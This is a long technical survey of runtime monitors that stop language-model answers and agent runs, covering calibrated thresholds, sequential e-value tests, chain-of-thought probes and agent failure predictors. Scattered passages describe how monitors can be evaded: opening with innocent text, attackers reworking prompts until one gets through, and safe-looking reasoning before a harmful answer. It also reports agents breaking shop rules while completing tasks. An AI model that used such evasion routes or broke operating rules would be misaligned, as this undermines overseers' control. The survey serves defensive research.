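The second term counts the next answer as a false alarm in advance. With 99 harmless answers and a target of 5%, the condition becomes (stopped answers + 1)/100 ≤ 0.05, so the provider can stop at most 4 of the 99. It sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of the 99 peak scores and stops any answer whose peak score is higher.

This works because a new harmless answer from the same source as the 99 is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to them. The monitor stops it only if it ranks among the top five, and the chance of that is 5%. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the classifier is or how its scores behave. It holds even for a useless classifier, although such a classifier catches few harmful answers.

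In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) prove the result for any bounded loss that never increases as the rule becomes more cautious. A provider could use it to limit the average share of harmful text that users see before a stop, since lowering the threshold never delays the stop. The provider would need calibration answers marked to show where the harmful text begins. If a more cautious rule can increase the loss, the guarantee can fail, and the true average loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

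The provider can limit the miss rate instead of the false-alarm rate by calibrating on harmful answers and choosing the highest threshold that misses few enough of them. One threshold can't guarantee that both rates are low, because if the classifier separates harmful from harmless answers poorly, a threshold that misses few harmful answers will also flag many harmless ones.

### An average guarantee and a stricter one

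*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over both new answers and the calibration sets the provider might have drawn. But a provider draws one set and then uses its threshold for months. With 99 answers in the calibration set, the true false-alarm rate is above 5% for about 44% of possible sets and above 8% for about 9% of them.

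A stricter method keeps the false-alarm rate below the target for, say, 95% of calibration sets. With the same 99 answers, it sets the threshold so that the monitor stops at most one of them instead of four. This lowers the average false-alarm rate to 2%, but the monitor catches less harm because its threshold is higher.

This method also needs more data. The minimum amount comes from the rule used in Gao's tests, which sets the threshold at the highest peak and requires (1 − α)ⁿ to be at most 5%. The last column of the table lists these minimums.

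| Target false-alarm rate | Fewest harmless answers, average guarantee | Fewest harmless answers, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

At these minimums the threshold must let every calibration answer through, so one odd answer with a very high score can make the monitor almost useless. With a larger set, the threshold can stop a few of them. A provider can collect enough harmless answers because they are common, but harmful ones are much rarer. To certify a miss rate of 5% with 95% confidence, the provider needs 59 harmful answers. If 3.66% of its traffic is harmful, it must label about 1,600 random answers to find them.

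Some classifiers don't produce scores that allow a useful threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. When the guard was allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of harmless cases, it kept about a tenth of its recall. For example, if a monitor stops an answer when any score exceeds the threshold, it might be allowed to stop at most 5% of harmless answers. If 6 of 99 harmless answers peak at exactly 1, any threshold below 1 stops at least those 6, which is too many. The threshold then has to be 1, which no score can exceed, so the monitor never stops an answer. Checking every token makes this more likely, because a single score of 1 is enough to put an answer's peak at 1.

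### From Wald's test to e-processes

A threshold on the highest score ignores everything else in the sequence. Three moderately high scores in a row may be better evidence of harm than one spike, and a sequential test can add up such evidence. Abraham Wald devised the first well-known test of this kind, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s for quality control in factories. It tracks the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the scores so far are in harmful and in harmless answers:

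$$M_t=\frac{p(s_1,\ldots,s_t\mid\text{harmful})}{p(s_1,\ldots,s_t\mid\text{harmless})}$$

Suppose a monitor scores each sentence, and each sentence has a 40% chance of scoring high in a harmful answer and a 10% chance in a harmless one, independently of the other sentences. Each high score multiplies the likelihood ratio of harmful to harmless by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each low score multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If the ratio starts at 1 and the scores are high, low, high, high, it becomes 4, 2.7, 10.7 and then 42.7.

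Wald's test ends when the ratio rises above an upper boundary, and it accepts the hypothesis that the answer is harmful, or when the ratio falls below a lower boundary, and it accepts the hypothesis that the answer is harmless. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, when the observations are independent, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. A monitor should use only the upper boundary. If it also used the lower one, it would stop checking an answer once it had declared it harmless, so an attacker could get past it by having the model open with enough innocent text.

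In harmless answers the ratio is a martingale, like V, the probability of eventual harm, in the earlier analysis. In the example, its average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 1. The limit on how often V can reach a threshold therefore has a counterpart here:

$$\Pr\big(M_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{for some }t\mid\text{harmless}\big)\ \le\ \alpha$$

This is Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once. For a 5% target, the monitor stops when the ratio reaches 20, which happens at the fourth sentence in the example. The 5% limit holds whether there are 15 checks or 15,000, and the provider doesn't have to fix the number beforehand. It also holds for any e-process, a broader class of non-negative running scores whose average over harmless answers is at most 1 no matter when the monitor stops.

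To the extent that the scores reveal V, the ratio that Einbinder and colleagues track is the current odds of harm divided by the starting odds. If 4% of answers are harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 24, and a ratio of 20 raises them to 20 to 24, which is a probability of 45%. Neither this test nor a calibrated threshold accounts for the harm that waiting could allow, so both would let an answer with a 40% probability of harm continue even if the next sentence would give the harmful instructions.

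Ville's inequality is often too cautious. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives the example of a test designed for a 5% error rate whose true rate is only 3.2%. When the number of checks has a known maximum, one can sometimes compute a lower threshold that still keeps the rate below 5%. The inequality also limits false alarms only for the hypothesis being tested. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) tests whether a signal drifts as a model reasons, and warns that its limit applies to false alarms about drift, not to wrong answers.

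### E-valuator

In practice, nobody knows how probable a sequence of scores is in harmful or harmless answers. The e-valuator method of Sadhuka and colleagues estimates the ratio of these two probabilities from examples. They built it for agents and step-by-step reasoning, so the monitor, called a verifier, scores each step. A false alarm here means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

The method splits the calibration runs into two halves. On one half, it trains a separate logistic regression for each step, which predicts from all the scores so far whether the run will succeed. Bayes' rule converts that prediction, ĝ, into an estimated ratio, where π is the share of runs that succeed:

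$$\hat M_t=\frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If 57% of runs succeed and the predicted probability of success after three steps is 0.3, the ratio is (0.7/0.3) × (0.57/0.43), or about 3.1, meaning the scores so far are about three times as probable in a failing run as in a successful one.

An estimated ratio isn't exactly a martingale, so Ville's threshold of 1/α may not control false alarms. E-valuator therefore sets the threshold using the other half of the data. It records the highest ratio in each successful run and applies the strict, high-confidence method described above. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, E-valuator targets 4.5% and allows a 0.5% chance that the calibration set is misleading. This requires at least 116 successful runs in that half.

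E-valuator was tested on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three sets of questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). The runs came from two agents that use tools and from Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning in steps. The verifiers were weak, ranking a random successful run above a random failed one only 59% to 70% of the time. E-valuator kept to its false-alarm target on all six sets. The HotpotQA results show how the methods differ at a target of 40%, which is much higher than most services would accept.

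| Method | False-alarm rate | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, with no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The calibrated threshold on the raw score catches less than half as many failures as e-valuator, but it also raises less than a third of the false alarms it is allowed. The verifier is a language model that writes its estimate as text. If it often repeats the same few round numbers, many runs share a peak score, and lowering the threshold to the next score would push the false alarm rate above the target. Part of e-valuator's advantage may therefore come from combining several scores, which breaks these ties.

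Stopping failed runs early also saves computation. On MATH, the model solved 57% of the problems when it finished every run. With e-valuator, it solved 49% and used 84% of the tokens. The other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens to solve about as many. But if the model skipped 16% of the problems at random, it would save about as many tokens as with e-valuator and still solve about 48% (0.84 × 57%), so e-valuator gains only about one percentage point at this setting. The gain is clearer in the best result that Sadhuka and colleagues report, where e-valuator kept up to 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens on one dataset.

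### One threshold or a sequential test

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether e-valuator's added complexity is worthwhile by comparing four methods on the same scores and calibration data. Two methods put a single threshold on the raw score, one with the average guarantee and one with the high-confidence guarantee. The other two were versions of e-valuator, one with its calibrated threshold and one with Ville's 1/α threshold.

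For mathematics, they used solutions to MATH problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solves 90% of them, and by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which solves 26%. A separate model scored each step. The high-confidence threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated e-valuator, and the average-guarantee threshold caught more than the high-confidence one. The version with Ville's threshold caught the most when the target was low, but with Mistral it raised more false alarms than allowed at targets of 5% and 10%. This failure is expected when the ratio is only an estimate, and Sadhuka and colleagues had seen it on several of their own datasets.

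The single thresholds raised correct alarms about halfway through the solution, and both versions of e-valuator raised theirs considerably later. This seems to contradict Sadhuka and colleagues, who found that e-valuator stopped failed runs earlier than a calibrated threshold on MATH. One possible reason is that Schirmer and colleagues average delay over only the failures that a method catches. Suppose one monitor catches 60 of 100 failures, all at the halfway point. A second monitor catches the same 60 at the halfway point and 20 more at 90% of the way through. The second monitor's average delay is 60%, so it looks slower, although it is never later than the first on any run. The scoring models also differed. If a good scorer's latest score already reflects everything that came before, combining it with earlier scores adds little.

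Schirmer and colleagues then tested the methods on detecting harmful text. For FineHarm, they used scores from the 1.5-billion-parameter streaming content monitor. For conversations in which people were hired to try to get harmful answers from a model, they used Llama Guard to score the conversation after each turn. All four methods stayed within their false-alarm targets.

| | FineHarm | Red-teaming conversations |
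|---|---|---|
| Source of the scores | monitor trained on FineHarm | Llama Guard |
| Share of harmful cases caught | close to 100% | below 80% |
| Methods that caught the most | single thresholds | e-valuator with calibrated threshold |
| Methods with the shortest delay | single thresholds | single thresholds |

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. The FineHarm result is optimistic because the monitor was trained on the same dataset's training portion. When the scores are good, a single threshold is probably the better choice, since it needs no extra classifiers. However, it treats every position alike. If a classifier tends to score harmless answers higher near the end, a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms there is too high for the beginning.

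In a further test with Mistral, the researchers replaced the scoring model with the log-probabilities that Mistral assigns to its own tokens, which require no extra computation. They took the lowest log-probability in each step as a sign of uncertainty. At a false-alarm target of about 30%, the methods caught around half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% using the scoring model. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 30% of solutions would catch 30% of the wrong ones, so the log-probabilities contain some information about mistakes, but not much.

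### How many stops are correct

A limit on the false-alarm rate doesn't limit the share of mistaken stops, which also depends on how common harm is. With π for the share of answers that are harmful, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

In Mishra and colleagues' collection of answers, 3.66% are harmful. At that rate, 10,000 answers would include 366 harmful and 9,634 harmless ones. A monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would stop 329 of the harmful answers and 482 of the harmless ones, so only 41% of its 811 stops would be correct.

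About half the prompts in this collection are labeled "malicious", which is probably a higher share than most services receive. The next table also shows the share of stops that are correct at a lower rate of harm, with 90% recall in every case.

| Share of answers that are harmful | False-alarm rate 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.66% | 41% | 77% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

The table's figures for the strict limits are optimistic, because recall falls as the threshold rises. They still show why providers aim for false-alarm rates far below the 5% common in research. If 3.66% of answers are harmful, the false-alarm rate can't exceed about 0.38% for nine in ten stops to be correct. Confirming with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit requires testing it on nearly 800 harmless answers. Better calibration alone brings a modest gain. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested better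 calibration on emails, 2% of which were phishing attempts, and found that it reduced false positives from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails.

Repeated checks also cause trouble for individual users. If each answer has a 5% chance of a false stop and the mistakes are independent, someone who asks for 20 harmless answers in a day has a 64% chance of losing at least one. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because someone who works on a sensitive subject will get many more than their share. In one of Gao's agent tests, a text monitor raised false alarms on 2 of 75 harmless cases, or 2.7%. Both were among the 14 cases that involved the messaging program Slack, a rate of 14%. These counts are tiny, but a guarantee about the average false alarm rate doesn't prevent false alarms from being concentrated in this way.

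### When live use differs from calibration

All the methods that learn a threshold from examples assume that live answers come from the same source as the calibration answers. This assumption can fail when providers change their models or users find new purposes for them. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a limit on how much the false-alarm rate can then rise. The limit uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is the sum of the distances for all the calibration answers, so with 99 answers and a distance of 0.01 for each, it allows the rate to rise by 99 percentage points.

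When new answers are independent of the calibration set, a simpler argument gives a more useful figure. Suppose 10% of harmless traffic is of a new kind and the monitor stops all of it, while still stopping 5% of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%. A shift of this size can't raise the average above about 15%, but people with the new use get no answers at all.

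If only the mix of prompts has changed, the provider can correct for it by weighting the calibration answers. For example, if programming questions make up 10% of the calibration set but 30% of live traffic, each programming answer should count three times and every other answer 0.78 times. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that correct weights restore the guarantee, and that the provider can estimate them from live prompts without labeling any answers. Weighting doesn't help when the model starts answering the same prompts differently.

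Thresholds have produced both more and fewer false alarms than intended. One of Gao's agent monitors had a target of 10% but raised false alarms in 14 of 75 harmless cases. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. In De Negri and colleagues' study of repetition, thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate gave 4.5% to 5.6% on new prompts from the same sources but less than 1% on prompts from other sources. The probes also reacted later on those prompts, and for Llama, the share of alarms that came before the repetition began fell from 59% to 20%.

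The guarantees also depend on the labels. The two people who checked answers for Mishra and colleagues agreed on 92.6% of them. The published counts imply that the second person considered 947 answers harmless and that the first person marked 68 of those as harmful. A monitor that always matched the first person's judgements would therefore have a false-alarm rate of 7.2% by the second person's standard. A target of 5% or 1% has little meaning until the provider decides whose standard applies.

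Labeling mistakes can move the threshold either way. Harmful answers mislabeled as harmless tend to have the highest peaks in the calibration set, so they raise the threshold and the monitor misses more harm. If labelers mark harmless but alarming answers as harmful, those answers drop out of the set, the threshold falls, and the monitor stops more harmless answers than the target allows.

When attackers change their methods, they mostly undermine a limit on the miss rate. A limit on false alarms concerns harmless answers, so it still holds as long as other users carry on as before. A limit on misses relies on future attacks resembling those in the calibration set. Attackers who can see when an answer stops will keep changing their prompts until one gets through, and that prompt will be a poor match for the old attacks, however many of them the calibration set contains.

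Frequent recalibration would help with ordinary changes in use, but the monitor biases the data used for it. Stopped answers have no ending, so nobody can tell which of them would have been harmless. If the provider leaves them out, the new calibration set lacks the harmless answers with the highest scores. For example, if the monitor stops 5% of harmless answers and the provider sets a new 5% threshold using only those that finished, the new threshold also stops 5% of the remaining 95%. This raises the false-alarm rate to 9.75%, and the rate rises again with each recalibration done this way. To avoid this, the provider can let the model finish a random sample of the stopped answers out of the user's sight, label them, and give each one extra weight to represent the stopped answers that the model didn't finish.

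## Stopping chains of thought and agents

Many models write out their reasoning, a chain of thought, before they answer, and some services hide it. The user sees none of this hidden reasoning, even if it is dangerous, so the harm h that the next chunk releases is zero. In the earlier comparison, stopping beat waiting only when V, the probability of eventual harm, exceeded C/(C + h), where C is the loss from a mistaken stop. With h = 0 that threshold is 1, which V cannot exceed. Stopping partway through the hidden reasoning saves computation but prevents no more harm than stopping at the end of it. The monitor can therefore read the whole chain of thought and decide just before the first visible token.

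Agents can present the opposite problem. An agent works in steps, each consisting of an action (usually a call to a software tool) and its result, and a single action can do all the harm. Suppose an agent is tidying a mailbox, with V = 0.1 and C = 1. If the next step only reads messages, h is 0 and the agent should continue. If the next step permanently deletes them and would do 40 units of harm in a bad run, the threshold falls to 1/41, or about 0.024, and the monitor should stop the agent. The monitor has to check the proposed action before it runs, because scoring the step after the result comes back is too late to prevent the harm.

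An irreversible action can look harmless. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026) describes a case from τ²-Bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. A customer wanted to return a hose and a backpack and exchange a pair of boots from the same order, and preferred the exchange if only one was possible. The agent tried the return first. That changed the order's status and blocked the exchange, and the agent had no tool for changing the status back.

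### Predicting the answer from unfinished reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave harmful requests to open reasoning models. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model answer from each cut. A judge labeled each answer safe or unsafe. Their linear probe reads the model's hidden state at the last token of the latest sentence. The table gives F1 scores for recognizing safe answers from the complete reasoning of s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model.

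| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on hidden states | 69 | 71 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the reasoning | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Harm classifier reading the reasoning | 52 | 52 | 59 |
| ModernBERT trained on the reasoning text | 44 | 32 | 65 |

The probe also beat seven graduate students on a sample of 60 cases. Students who had studied 100 labeled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had picked up irrelevant cues such as length.

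The hidden-state probe's advantage was less clear for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning. The probe had the higher F1 (58 against 52), but a harm classifier that read the text by paragraph had the larger area under the precision-recall curve (61 against 54), so whether the probe does better depends on the threshold.

With s1.1-7B, the probe's F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues conclude that reliable prediction requires about half of the reasoning. The probe achieved much of its final score from the prompt alone, as did several of the classifiers that Mishra and colleagues tested on ordinary answers.

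In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models and found that a probe's performance depends heavily on how it combines tokens. A probe that read only the latest token ranked a harmful outcome above a harmless one 72% of the time on average. When the probe kept the strongest signals from all the tokens so far, the average rose to 92.5%. Language models that read the reasoning as text scored between 66% and 88%. Predictions of harm improved gradually as the reasoning went on, while predictions of mathematical errors were close to their best after the first 5%.

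In 3% to 12% of cases, safe-looking reasoning came before a harmful answer. These are the cases where a monitor of hidden states would be most useful, but the probes caught only about 40% of them when false alarms were limited to 5%. Probes trained only to recognize harmful text did nearly as well as probes trained on the models' actual answers (92% against 96% on average), so some of the high scores may come from recognizing a dangerous subject.

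In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found a signal even earlier, in the hidden state at the first token of reasoning. A probe on that state ranked refusals above compliant answers 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the type of prompt. A classifier given only the text of that token performed close to chance. But the hidden state also reflects the entire prompt, which the text classifier never saw, so this comparison doesn't show that hidden states predict refusals better than text does.

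Their sampling experiment is better evidence that the outcome is settled early. They cut chains of thought at several points and sampled eight final answers from each cut. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This score is 0 when all eight answers agree and at least 0.44 when they don't. After 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, so more than half of the cuts at that point must have produced unanimous answers.

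A model's written reasoning can suggest more indecision than there is. Ri and colleagues located the points where the reasoning switched between leaning toward refusal and toward compliance. At 73% to 77% of these points, at least 95% of the sampled answers were already of one kind, either refusals or compliant answers. A monitor that lowered its risk estimate whenever the model wrote that it shouldn't help would often be wrong.

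These findings are compatible if the outcome is largely settled early but a small probe can detect it only after more reasoning. However, the probe scores are mostly based on comparisons between different prompts, so they may partly reflect the request, as ForeSight's scores may. *Operational Proto-Introspection* addresses the equivalent problem for correct and incorrect answers.

 

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states from early in the reasoning add little to predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline includes each question's difficulty, but they still help to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Other evidence suggests that hidden-state probes miss specific mistakes. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil and Belkhiter (2026) tested a correctness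 probe on wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter model. The probe missed 81% of the cases in which a single step had made the reasoning unrecoverable.

A service can also stop a chain of thought because of its content. *SFCoT* (2026) describes a system that scores each reasoning step and halts generation at a clearly unsafe one. This system could stop what *Chain of Risk* (2026) calls a "leak", in which the model explores dangerous details in its reasoning and then refuses. If the reasoning is hidden, the user loses little, since they would have received a refusal anyway. If the service displays the reasoning, stopping it may prevent real harm. But *Chain of Risk* also describes an "escape", in which fairly harmless reasoning about a fictional game leads to usable harmful recipes. To catch an escape, a monitor must also check the answer.

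### Failure within the next few steps

PrefixGuard is a monitor for agents that estimates the probability that a run will end in failure within H more steps. It learns from final outcomes alone. For a run of T steps, the label after step t is

$$p_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the run fails and } T-t\le H\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The horizon H is measured back from the end of the run, not from the agent's mistake. In a failed run of 20 steps with H = 3, the labels are 1 from step 17 onward and 0 before that, even if the agent made its fatal mistake at step 5. With no limit on H, every step of a failed run is labeled 1.

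A fixed program records the tool, arguments, result and other details of each step. A small network sorts these records into 16 or 32 event types learned during training. A recurrent network, which updates a memory at every step, then turns the sequence of events into a risk score. The researchers set the alarm threshold by conformal calibration on successful runs, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

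PrefixGuard was tested on WebArena (tasks on websites), τ²-Bench, SkillsBench and TerminalBench (tasks on a command line). Averaged over horizons, the share of failed runs it caught ranged from 56% on WebArena to 93% on τ²-Bench. At its first alarm, an average of 15% to 39% of a failed run remained, counting missed failures as zero. For four older methods from process monitoring and log analysis, the average was 3% to 12%. One of these older methods caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run left.

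The choice of horizon affects both measures:

| Horizon | τ²-Bench, failures caught | τ²-Bench, run left | SkillsBench, failures caught | SkillsBench, run left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 99.7% | 17% | 74% | 6% |
| 8 steps | 98.8% | 26% | 55% | 13% |
| 15 steps (τ²-Bench) or 32 (SkillsBench) | 86% | 38% | 55% | 33% |
| No limit | 88% | 55% | 70% | 56% |

A longer horizon gives earlier warnings but often catches fewer failures. It labels more early steps as risky, and many of those look like steps in successful runs, so the scores separate failing runs from successful ones less well. This trade-off doesn't hold on SkillsBench, where the version with no limit beats the 8-step and 32-step versions on both measures. On WebArena, the version with no limit accounts for most of the average warning time. With finite horizons, only 4% to 10% of the run was left when the warning came, which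 is within the range of the older methods.

The unlimited version may owe part of this to recognizing hard tasks. Every test task also appears in the training data, and when this version caught a failure on SkillsBench, it raised the alarm after only a fifth of the run on average. Huang and colleagues haven't measured performance on new tasks or agents. On τ²-Bench, the false-alarm rate was 11% to 13%, above the target at every horizon.

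### Successful runs that broke the rules

The researchers also use the same events to build a small automaton like those used in runtime verification. They arrange the training runs in a tree, where runs that begin with the same events share a branch, and then merge nodes if their failure rates and what follows them are similar. The maximum difference in failure rates shrinks with more data, from 27 percentage points for two nodes with 100 visits each to 2.7 for two with 10,000 each. The automata averaged 5 to 32 states, depending on the setting, and kept about 91% of the recurrent network's area under the precision-recall curve.

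An automaton can also be used to check rules that the risk score does not cover. The researchers wrote five rules for τ²-Bench's retail tasks. Two of these are that an order's status must permit the requested operation and that refunds must go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. They combined a monitor for each rule with the automaton, then checked each violation they found against the original record, because an automaton can join pieces of different runs into a path that no agent took.

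The researchers found violations in 19 of 94 failed runs and in 21 of 265 successful ones. In five of the 21, the shop's software never rejected the action. They derived the rules by inspecting failures in the same set of runs, so the rates may not apply to other agents. Still, the result shows that an agent can break a rule and complete its task, and training on final outcomes labels every step of such a run as safe.

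### How well failure shows partway through

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a run. Its reference method uses the size of the run and the dependencies between its steps. On 376 runs by software agents, this method ranked a failed run above a successful one 74% of the time after a quarter of the run and 80% of the time with the complete record. On this measure, a simple model based on size and event counts scored 63% at the quarter mark, but a more flexible model based only on size scored 79%. Adding dependencies to the flexible model made no clear difference at 25%, 50% or 75%. On 660 customer-service runs, no method reached 70% at any point.

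Length helps predict failure in the software runs because failed runs tend to be shorter. But during a live run, the final length is unknown, so a monitor can't be set to act at the 25% mark. If a test cuts each run at that mark and gives the monitor 10 steps, the full run must have 40, so the number of steps gives away the final length. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) measured this leak with a monitor rebuilt from another paper. The monitor scored 63% at the 25% mark but 57% at a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run.

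They also show that a monitor can score well without using any information from the run. In their example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run by its task's failure rate ranks failures above successes 90% of the time, but it can't distinguish good attempts at the same task from bad ones. On a large set of real runs, such a predictor scored 94.5% overall and exactly 50% among runs of the same task.

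When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, early monitors scored between 50% and 55%. For agents built on Llama 3 models, the score rose from 52% after two turns to 65% after twenty, but for a stronger coding model it stayed at chance. Across 17 models, failures were easiest to predict for the weakest (83%), and scores for the two strongest were 44% and 49%. Better agents may therefore be harder to monitor in this way. PrefixGuard's results don't separate good and bad attempts at the same task, so we can't tell from them how accurate it would be on this test.

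### Stopping to save money

Most work on agent failure aims to save computation. *EarlyEval* (2026) halts benchmark runs once the outcome is clear, including runs that are about to succeed, because the tester only needs the result. *Divergent Paths* (2026) also stops both runs heading for success and runs heading for failure. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, it ended 45% of runs early on τ²-Bench with 84% accuracy and saved 20% of the steps.

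Users who need the task done also lose out when a monitor stops a run that would have succeeded. On one standard set of programming tasks, *StopLoss* kept 99% of the successful runs and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%, but it stopped only 5% of the failures. On a harder set with the same agent, it lowered that cost by 24% and stopped 35 of 69 failing runs. But it also stopped about 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded, so more than half of its stops were mistakes. Its false-alarm rate was 28%, against a target of 5%.

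The monitor must also cost little to run. In the same tests, Claude Opus 5 ranked failures better than any other monitor on one set of runs, but using it raised the cost per solved task by 35%.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets and found that choosing which tasks to attempt saved more than stopping runs early. Adding an early monitor to task selection gave no improvement. In their main test, stopping began to help only when the monitor could correctly rank attempts at the same task about 84% to 93% of the time, depending on the budget. Waiting longer before stopping a run may help. They note that the monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), which reduced token use by 15% to 20%, raises no alarms in the first 20 steps.

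### From failure to harm

A monitor that predicts failure can wait like this because stopping late wastes only a few more steps. But a monitor meant to prevent harm has to stop the agent before the harmful action, which may come at step 3 of a 40-step run. If the agent sends money at that step, an alarm halfway through the run is too late to prevent it.

Failure is also a poor substitute for harm as a training target. A monitor that flagged all 94 failed retail runs and none of the successful ones would catch only 19 of the 40 runs with a known rule violation, and 75 of its 94 alarms would be for runs with no known violation. Failed runs did break the rules more often than successful ones (20% against 8%), so a failure score gives some information about harm. But the labels used to train these monitors count a run as a success even when the agent has competently carried out a criminal's request.

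There is less direct evidence on harmful runs, and some of it is discouraging. In Gao's test with planted instructions, the monitor caught no cases when the false-alarm rate was limited to 5%.

Stopping an agent can itself do harm. If a monitor stops the agent after it has canceled an order but before it has placed the replacement, the customer has neither. The harm from a mistaken stop therefore varies from step to step, and a monitor should, where possible, stop the agent when its work is in a consistent state, unless the next action is dangerous.

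The methods for predicting failure carry over to harmful actions better than the scores do. Researchers could train a monitor like PrefixGuard to predict a harmful action within H steps by labeling the steps before harmful actions instead of the steps before the end of a failed run. They would need records of many harmful actions, which are much rarer than failures. They would also need repeated attempts at the same task, some with the harmful action and some without, to check that the monitor detects dangerous runs and not just dangerous tasks.

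## Cutting, holding back and rewriting: what each can prevent

When a monitor raises an alarm, a service can cut the answer off, hold back text the user hasn't seen yet, or replace that text. Computer security researchers have worked out which rules each response can enforce, because firewalls and operating systems can respond to a misbehaving program in the same ways.

### What halting can enforce

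Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, meaning rules for which every violating run has a bad prefix. Suppose a run would break a rule if it ended at a certain point, but a longer version of it would obey the rule. Because the program might end at that point, the monitor has to stop it before it gets there, which also prevents the acceptable longer run.

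Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, made the result exact. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning whatever it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning it leaves unchanged any run that already obeys the rule. A monitor that can only halt meets both requirements for every "reasonable" safety property and for no other rule. A rule is reasonable if a computer can decide whether a finite run obeys it and if the empty run obeys it. The empty run has to obey the rule because the monitor may have to halt before the first step. For example, an empty answer obeys "never prints a phone number" but breaks "at some point gives a helpline".

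Schneider notes that halting too early can't break a safety property. A monitor that stops the turning answer at token 90, after the announcement, therefore still enforces the rule against usable steps. It isn't transparent, though, because it also cuts off the roughly two in 100 answers with that prefix that would have stayed harmless. Halting monitors are also easy to combine, since running several together enforces all their rules.

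The theory assumes that the monitor examines each step before it takes effect. A service that displays each token before checking it doesn't meet that assumption, so it lacks even the guarantee for safety properties. A monitor can also enforce a rule perfectly while preventing little harm. If the rule forbids complete ten-digit phone numbers, the monitor may let nine digits through, which leaves the user only ten numbers to try.

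### What suppression and insertion add

Ligatti and colleagues compare the halting monitor, which they call a truncation automaton, with an edit automaton, which can also suppress a program's steps or insert its own. The program continues as if its steps had been carried out, but the edit automaton holds them back until together they form a run that obeys the rule, then releases them all. Databases handle transactions in much the same way. On finite runs, edit automata can enforce every reasonable property, whether or not it is a safety property.

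In a chat service, truncation means cutting the stream, suppression means holding text back, and insertion means adding a sentence or substituting another answer. The three rules from the earlier discussion of runtime verification need different powers:

| Rule | Cutting | Holding back | Inserting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never prints a phone number | works if the cut comes before the last digit appears | works, and the answer can continue without the number | can put "number removed" in its place |
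| At some point gives a helpline | can't enforce it | works only by showing nothing until the helpline arrives | can add the helpline at the end |
| Every claim is eventually sourced | can't enforce it | can keep each claim back until its source arrives | can add a source only if the monitor can find one |

Holding text back also solves the problem of the bleach answer. The monitor can hide the first sentence, which states the myth, until "It won't" arrives and then release both sentences. This works only if the monitor waits to see whether its alarm clears instead of ending the answer at the first alarm.

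The sourcing rule can force the monitor to hold back nearly the whole answer. This happens when the model always makes a new claim before sourcing the last one, because no prefix is then fully sourced until the end. Ligatti and colleagues use the same pattern, in a program that opens and closes resources, to illustrate a rule that edit automata can't enforce on infinite runs.

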